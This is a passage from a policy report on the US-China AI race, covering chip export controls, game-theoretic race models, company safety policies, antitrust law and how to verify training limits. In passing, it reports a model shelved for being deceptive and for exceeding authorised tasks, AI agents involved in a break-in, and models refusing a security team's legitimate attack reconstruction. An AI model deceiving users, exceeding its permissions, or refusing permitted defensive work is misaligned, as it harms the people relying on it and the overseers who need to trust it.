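Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries. One supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this route. The rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires exporters to get a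 licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates what different policies would do to the gap. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent:

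| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China struggles to make chips | Gap in 2030 if China succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforce strict controls on renting, smuggling and chip sales | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict export controls leave the United States further ahead whether China's chipmaking succeeds or struggles. However, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that strict controls would push China to make its own chips sooner. If strict controls made China succeed where looser ones would have left it struggling, the gap in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, partly because export controls also restrict the manufacturing it needs. That favours strict controls, at least for the rest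 of this decade.

Amodei's plan for pacing AI development relies on export controls, and AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) makes any slowdown conditional on Chinese restraint.

### When a few months could be decisive

Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which sells AI-driven weapons, thinks self-improving AI could make a lost lead impossible to regain. In a podcast interview quoted in *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), he contrasts this with the Cold War, when the United States could close a missile gap by building more missiles.

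The same lead in time gives a larger advantage when abilities grow faster. If two countries follow the same path six months apart, and an ability doubles every *D* months, the leader has 2^(6/*D*) times as much of that ability as the follower. That is 1.4 times as much if the ability doubles once a year, four times if it doubles every three months, and 64 times if it doubles every month. A country with 64 times its rival's ability to find flaws in software might be able to disable its rival's defences before the rival caught up.

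The same process could make a halt much more damaging. If Chinese AI began to improve itself during a three-month American halt and doubled the speed of Chinese research, China would do in those three months what would previously have taken six, erasing the whole American lead. If it made research five times as fast, China would end the halt nine months ahead, and American laboratories might be unable to catch up.

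Whether China could do this with few chips depends on what limits research. In one model, Forethought holds compute fixed and lets AI systems do all the research on AI software, so each improvement can speed up the next without any new chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead assumes that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments. In that case, extra researchers, whether human or AI, would not help much, and the American advantage in chips would be good protection against a sudden Chinese advance. Nobody has tested either assumption on AI that does all of its own research because, according to Rhodium Group, such AI does not yet exist.

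Brose's argument is therefore a good reason not to stop when AI is about to take over AI research and a rival is close behind, but a much weaker reason to avoid a slowdown when progress is steadier.

### Being first or making better use of AI

Even a large lead in AI models helps a country only if people use them. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describe innovation as one of five races between the United States and China. Others include bringing AI into national security organisations and the economy, and shaping the technology the rest of the world uses. Mittelsteadt, in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, argues from history that countries that spread a new technology most effectively have grown faster than those that merely invented it first.

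The Chinese government seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to apply AI across the economy rather than build artificial general intelligence. Alexander describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which the country accepts being one or two years behind in models while it catches up in chips and uses its strength in applications. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* finds that China is strong in factory automation, vehicles and logistics, where its firms have long experience of deploying new technology on a large scale.

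A slightly weaker model can also be more useful than the best one. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's security team asked leading American models to help reconstruct the attack, but the models refused because the work resembled hacking. Cain reports that the team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. American chips can even help Chinese models spread, since data centres full of them also run Chinese models for customers (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*).

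This evidence mostly concerns economic strength, which builds up over years. It is less relevant to a cyberattack, in which the side that finds a flaw first may need only a few days. But how much a country can use AI also depends on its compute. Parrack argues that if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers, in companies or in cyber defence. If the United States had nine units of compute and China had one, and each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China 0.5, or 17 times as much. If four American laboratories each used half a unit separately, the United States would still have 14 times as much left as China.

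Pacing limits research but not the use of existing models, so those chips would still be available to run them. It would therefore do the United States little harm in any contest over who makes the best use of AI, and the most harm in a contest that the first country to automate AI research would win outright.

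## Whether competition makes developers less careful

A developer has a reason to cut corners if it expects whoever finishes first to win everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this incentive.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *m* and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster harms every team.

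A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is how much the team dislikes losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. This is less odd than it sounds, because a developer can know its own budget without knowing how hard the problem is. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. In equilibrium no team can gain by changing its safety level alone:

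1. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*m*.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the team gains *dse*/*m*.
3. The team's own AI is now more likely to fail, but this matters only if the team wins. The expected loss is *d*/*n*.
4. The gain equals the loss when *se*/*m* = 1/*n*, which gives

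*s* = *m*/(*ne*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With *m* = *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when two teams compete and 0.2 when five do, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. With more rivals, a team gains as much as before by cutting corners, but it is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter.

The teams would all prefer that everyone be more careful. When five teams each choose a safety level of 0.2, each can expect a payoff of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If all five took complete precautions, each could expect 0.2, but any one of them could then do better by cutting its safety a little.

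### When teams know where they stand

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more. The table applies their formulas with *e* = 1 and gives the chance of disaster:

| Teams | Spread of capability, *m* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
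| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second team, so it is less careful when that team is close behind. With *e* = 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. Amodei's plan to use part of the American lead to work on safety relies on similar reasoning.

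The model assumes that teams choose once, cannot react to each other, and know exactly how much risk they are taking. It leaves out customers, courts and regulators. It also assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If the reduction were only *k* units, the same derivation would give *s* = *m*/(*kne*). At *k* = 0.5, five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and two teams would take complete precautions. The result therefore depends heavily on how much safety work slows a company down, and nobody has measured *k* for AI.

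### What later models change

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the best-placed team always wins. In its model of two states, luck also matters, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 percent of the time when decisiveness is 6, and more than 99 percent of the time when it is 50.

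More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may feel less pressure to race if the gap is wide, or cut corners on safety if it is narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, which in the case they plot means a decisiveness above about 6.

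They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own in a hurry. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that a false belief about a rival can speed up a race, but the number of missiles doesn't show whether their builders took less care.

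A country that is behind may also use a technology before it knows how to make it safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that that country holds back unless it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government telling them to. Each firm can change its speed at any time and can see what the other has built. There is no danger until the more advanced firm passes a safety threshold, which rises at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate *G*. If they keep to the threshold instead, profits grow at *gG*. Both are better off keeping to the threshold if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is at least as large as the growth they give up, (1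 − *g*)*G*. For example, if profits would grow by 10 percent a year under racing and the threshold rises at half of top speed, the break-even risk is about 5 percent a year.

Either firm might still hope to pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race if the risk is low and pace themselves if it is high. At risk levels in between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, so they would tolerate more risk than people who also stand to lose their lives.

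Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that ignorance is safest. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot respond to what they learn. AI companies watch each other for years and change course, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions are more realistic on this point.

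#### How much one careful company achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race quantitatively, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies go too fast because each wants the prize for leading the market and counts only its own share of the danger it creates for all of them.

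Gan measures these incentives by how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a company accepts it. Three companies bound by a common rule would require a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, while a racing company would require 8.3 points, or 33 times as much. Most of this difference comes from the prize for winning the race.

| | Share of compute spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
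|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

If one of three companies adopts the common rule alone, its rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Requiring more safety work also helps less than it could, because the companies would respond by racing harder. If all three had to spend 25 percent of their compute on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent.

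These figures are not evidence that real companies race, because Gan set the strength of the competition so that three companies would choose to spend half their compute on research. The 75 percent is the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure. With a starting figure of 25 percent, the common rule still lowers the risk, to about 4 percent, but the gap is much smaller. Gan also leaves out the money companies earn from customers in the meantime, which would give them another reason to put compute into serving current models.

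Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn agree in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that dividing an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. They also identify a market size above which firms race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. They find that mergers can help in some settings, which is awkward for anyone who also worries about a few companies having too much power.

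### Experiments and games

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, who had played in 172 pairs. In the game, each participant ran a company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved it forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100, or split it if the two were level.

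A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development could expect about 59 each. If both always chose unsafe development in the 90 percent group, they could expect about 7. But a little risk was very profitable even in that group. A player who made one unsafe choice against a rival who made none would take the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of losing it, an expected payoff of about 99.

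Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. Participants made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, participants tended to copy their rivals. Among those who had just played safe and were level with their rival, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one.

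The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Participants who were behind were more likely to take risks if both players had just played safe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. If the participant had just made an unsafe choice and the rival had not, being behind was estimated to make risk-taking less likely. More importantly, no participants developed the technology without a rival, so the experiment can show how people behave within a race but not whether racing made them less careful. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

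In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game in groups of two to five. Adding competitors had no consistent effect because each model behaved differently. Some models could recite the rules but could not reliably track the race or calculate their expected payoffs. The results are therefore a poor guide to what human executives would do.

Role-playing games allow more complex decisions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising* held between 2020 and 2024. Players usually form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research budget among AI technologies and can take two political actions, openly or in secret. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, and in at least 39 sessions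 some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

The company teams generally raced each other. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Cooperation usually required a government to step in, and even then players often deceived each other.

The people who reported these patterns had also designed the game, run the sessions and decided the outcomes of players' actions. They had written records of only 17 sessions. Many players came from groups already worried about AI, so they may have acted out a race because they expected one. The game is useful for finding ways an agreement might fail, but not for estimating how often real companies neglect safety.

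### Rules that companies have relaxed

Companies consider their rivals when they set their own safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, to say that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause makes some sense, since one company's safeguards do less good when people can get the same help elsewhere. But if every company had such a clause, one careless developer could lead the others to weaken their safeguards.

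Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping a commitment to pause training. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had linked levels of AI capability to the safeguards each would require. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the new version the most significant update so far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

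There are at least three explanations for the change, and all of them may be partly true:

- **Competition.** Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.
- **Experience.** Anthropic (2026) said that it had learned a great deal about the policy's strengths and shortcomings in more than two years of using it.
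- **Convenience.** Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic should not have made a commitment it wasn't ready to keep. He prefers an open retreat to breaking the promise quietly later.

The executive's remark is unusually direct evidence for the first explanation, because companies seldom admit that rivals have influenced their safety rules. But it is not conclusive, because a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has good reason to blame its competitors, which sounds better than calling the promise inconvenient. Nine months later, Anthropic also delayed a training run without any such rule in place, so giving up the commitment did not mean it would never slow down.

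Shorter testing is just as hard to interpret. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. An automated test may find in an hour what once took a week, but it may also miss a danger that nobody thought to look for, so the number of days alone cannot show whether testing became less thorough.

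Money adds to the pressure. In September 2026 Martin noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations of over a trillion dollars, which gave them a strong incentive not to slow down. But Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering, and investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its training delay.

### Resignations in the autumn of 2026

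Some of the strongest criticism came from employees. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) describes the departure of David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. He had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

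People in such jobs see things that outsiders can't, and they give up a great deal by leaving. But two resignations are weak evidence of how thousands of other employees see their companies, and satisfied employees rarely make the news. A bad safety culture may also have causes other than competition, since monopolies and state agencies have sometimes neglected safety too.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio told safety-minded employees to do the same, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). If many skilled people left, the companies might slow down or feel pressure to improve. But someone else, possibly less concerned about the risks, would take over their work, and fewer people inside would be able to object to a release or warn the public. The appeal therefore makes most sense to someone who thinks that employees have little influence on these decisions.

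### Companies that have held back

OpenAI also provides the clearest recent example of restraint. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it did so because the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cited a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

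OpenAI gave up a product launch while competing with other developers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition always overrides caution. However, a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so the company may have had commercial reasons to withhold it. OpenAI had also disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier, and another incident so soon would have been especially damaging. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short.

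Lawsuits also give developers a reason to be careful. In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and the company also faced more than a dozen private suits (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Businesses are also unlikely to trust their customers' data to an agent that ignores instructions. In the race model, both pressures make cutting safety more expensive.

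They work best against faults that customers notice and courts can trace to one company. They do less about a model that behaves well in public but is dangerous inside the laboratory, or about a rare disaster that would bankrupt the company anyway. Competition may therefore make products more reliable while leaving companies too careless about the largest risks.

To separate these effects, researchers would have to follow the same company over time. They could check whether it tests models for less time, and overrules more warnings from its safety staff, when a rival is about to release something. Companies do not publish such records, but the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside every frontier company could collect them.

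### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

If each company is less careful than all of them would like, the obvious remedy is an agreement to be more careful, but US antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If frontier companies agreed to delay releasing better models, a court might see that as an agreement to limit output.

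Two old antitrust cases show why AI companies' lawyers would worry about an agreement to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that barred professional engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making a similar claim.

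A limit on research could help customers. Gan points out that it would free compute to serve them, so companies could supply more of their current models, although better ones would arrive later. A cartel usually does the opposite, restricting supply to raise prices. But Gan's model does not include prices, so it cannot show that customers would gain.

Agreements on safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law than agreements on the speed of development. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standard-setting. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't limit how fast its signatories develop AI, but Gan cites a law firm's warning that it may still raise antitrust concerns because they promised to meet regularly to set safety standards.

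The government could remove much of this risk in several ways:

| Measure | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A letter from the Justice Department | Tell the companies that it does not intend to challenge a particular agreement | States and private parties could still sue |
| A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Give companies a defence in antitrust suits if they follow a plan the government sponsors | Congress wrote the law to secure supplies for national defence, so using it for a slowdown would be untested |
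| An exemption passed by Congress | Protect agreements on the pace of research | Companies might use it to keep out competitors |
| A binding limit on all frontier companies | Make a private agreement unnecessary | Officials would have to choose the limit and enforce it |

Sacks's fear of a cartel is a reason to draft an exemption narrowly. Congress could limit the exemption to research speed, testing and security, and forbid any discussion of prices, wages or customers. It could also require the companies to publish their agreement, open their meetings to government observers and admit new competitors on equal terms. An expiry date would force legislators to check whether the agreement had improved safety.

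An exemption would make an agreement legal, but in Gan's model a voluntary agreement would not last, because each company would still gain by secretly speeding up once the others had slowed down. Outside evaluators could make cheating harder to hide and a binding law could punish it, but neither would apply to a developer in China.

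## Whether rival states can agree to restraint and check it

American law does not bind developers in China, so slowing AI development in both countries would require an agreement between their governments. Each government would have to believe that the other was complying.

The United States and China are in a security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, another feels less safe and arms in turn, and both can end up worse off even if neither meant to attack. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the danger is greatest when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI makes the two hard to tell apart, since the same model can help repair a country's software or attack a rival's. It is less certain that AI favours attackers, because defenders can use it too.

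In a September 2026 essay calling for pacing, Amodei wrote that pacing the whole world would require China's cooperation, but he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China. He thinks these controls make a slowdown safe, though a Chinese official could reasonably see them as a plan to stop China from catching up.

### China's stated position

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development of AI. Guo was answering a question about the essay, according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

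According to several headlines, Beijing described the calls for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Beijing, and Stan's (2026) *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* also cited a response from the commerce ministry. The phrase does not appear in Xinhua's account of Guo's remarks, so it may have come from another official. Guo objected to confrontation but, in the words Xinhua published, neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

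Chinese policy documents are more favourable to international rules than this exchange suggests. The government's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 gives the United Nations a central role and promises help to poorer countries. The same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. A safety framework that Chinese regulators supported in September 2025 lists loss of human control among the risks of AI. According to Castillo and Chan, the head of the Ministry of State Security called a year later for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks.

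These documents show that Chinese officials take the danger seriously enough to put it in writing, but the documents don't commit China to a limit on training. China is also behind in chips, which gives it a selfish reason to favour open access and rules made at the United Nations.

### Is China racing for the same goal?

China's main economic plan for AI, the "AI Plus" policy, focuses on using the technology. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it in August 2025, with targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. This fits the Brookings specialist's testimony that Chinese policymakers care more about applications than about artificial general intelligence.

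Some Chinese companies want more than that. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal, and DeepSeek's founder has long said his company is trying to build general intelligence. The state could adopt that goal later. It could also be pursuing it in secret, though a project on the scale of the largest American ones would take a large share of the country's scarce chips from the companies that AI Plus depends on.

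The available evidence therefore suggests that China is competing hard in AI but has not committed to a race for superintelligence. That makes an agreement easier to imagine, because Beijing would be giving up something that is not yet central to its plans. But models good enough to automate office work may also be good enough to speed up AI research, so China could come close to superintelligence without making it a goal.

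American terminology adds to the confusion because the Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. A Chinese reader could take an American statement about leading in SI as a declaration of the race that Chinese planners would most fear.

### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments took several steps in the autumn of 2026:

- In September, officials discussed AI during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. American and Chinese officials had already held separate talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.
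- From 23 to 25 September, Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".
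- On 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence".
- On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

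The American and Chinese texts on the September visit nearly match. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House expected the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese government expected it "in" November. Xiong's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither that exchange nor the military promise that Bessent described, so the public wording of that promise comes only from the American side.

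Neither government has agreed to develop AI more slowly. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls three days before the meeting. Bessent saw no conflict between the military promise and competition. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

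The promise about military decisions extends one that Xi made with President Joe Biden in November 2024, when both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both promises are easy to make because no general wants a machine to start a war by itself. They are also almost impossible to check. An inspector examining a drone could not tell whether its software would wait for a person's approval in battle, and an engineer could change that software in minutes.

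The incident channel could do more good. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a quick message from Washington might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But OpenAI took about a week to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face break-in, and until then the American government could have sincerely denied that any American system was involved. The channel would therefore work much better if companies had to report incidents quickly to their own governments. It also works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

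### How a verifiable limit would work

A limit on training would need far more than a telephone line. Barnett describes one based on the draft agreement by MIRI's Technical Governance Team:

1. Governments forbid training runs above a certain amount of compute.
2. They gather every cluster of AI chips above a certain size in data centres that inspectors can monitor.
3. They track chip production so that new chips go only to those data centres.
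4. Monitoring equipment checks that nobody is using the chips for forbidden training, and shows whether anyone has tampered with it.
5. Governments restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on general capabilities or on spreading one training run across many sites.
6. Each country lets its rivals check all of this.

MIRI's draft sets the cap at 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, and monitors clusters larger than 16 H100 chips. The two numbers belong together. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. Sixteen of them would therefore take

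10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or five years, to reach the cap. Universities and small companies could keep clusters of that size without inspectors, at least until better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

Most parts of such a system exist only in some weaker form:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | EU and Californian laws that give developers extra duties above a threshold | A ban on training above one |
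| Monitored sites | A few large data centres that hold most AI computing power and that satellites can find | An international register and a right of entry |
| Tracking of production | A handful of factories and suppliers, and American export licences | A complete record of chips already sold |
| Monitoring of chip use | Security features in some chips, and research prototypes | Equipment that rival states have tested and trust |
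| Limits on research | Secrecy rules for some military work | An agreed list of forbidden AI research and a way to check it |
| Inspection | Experience from nuclear and chemical treaties | Any inspectors for AI |

Monitoring what chips compute is the hardest technical problem, because inspectors must recognise a forbidden training run without learning a company's secrets. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the weights they were training. The developer would later submit a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen segments on trusted computers to see whether the fingerprints matched. If a developer had falsified 5 percent of the segments, 60 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one falsified segment.

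In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe a wider set of tools, made up of six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. The researchers think states could eventually check an agreement this way, but some of the technology still has to be built and tested against attack.

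Using several approaches makes a missed violation much less likely if they fail independently. If each had a 50 percent chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6 percent of the time. But features and devices on chips reveal nothing about a building that inspectors do not know exists. For a secret site, only the three approaches that rely on people would work, and at the same odds all three would miss the violation 12.5 percent of the time.

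If states don't trust the monitoring equipment, they could demand to see everything the chips run. Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This would be convincing, but it would also prevent anyone from using existing AI models on those chips.

### Chips that inspectors never see

An honest government can find and register every chip in its territory and still be unable to prove to a rival that no unregistered chips remain. Armed forces keep some chips in sensitive data centres and may refuse to let foreigners in. Barnett adds that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it begins.

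How much a hidden site matters depends on its size. The table assumes that each H100 needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, and trains at 40 percent of its top speed:

| Hidden H100s | Power needed | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

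A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellite images would probably reveal its cooling equipment and power lines. A site with 10,000 chips could sit inside a large military base without looking unusual. By the estimate described earlier, the chips smuggled into China are equivalent to about a million H100s, so a 10,000-chip site would need only about 1 percent of them.

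Inspectors could ask for limited access to a military base, perhaps to measure its electricity use or to look through a building while its owners covered unrelated equipment. Such visits would reduce suspicion, but an army that runs commercial AI models for planning and intelligence has a legitimate reason to own thousands of chips, so inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

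Secret research poses a similar problem, since a state may keep inspectors out of a classified programme even when it contains nothing forbidden. But if fifty leading researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same town, foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice. Watching researchers may no longer reveal a secret programme once AI systems take over the research.

### Two arms treaties

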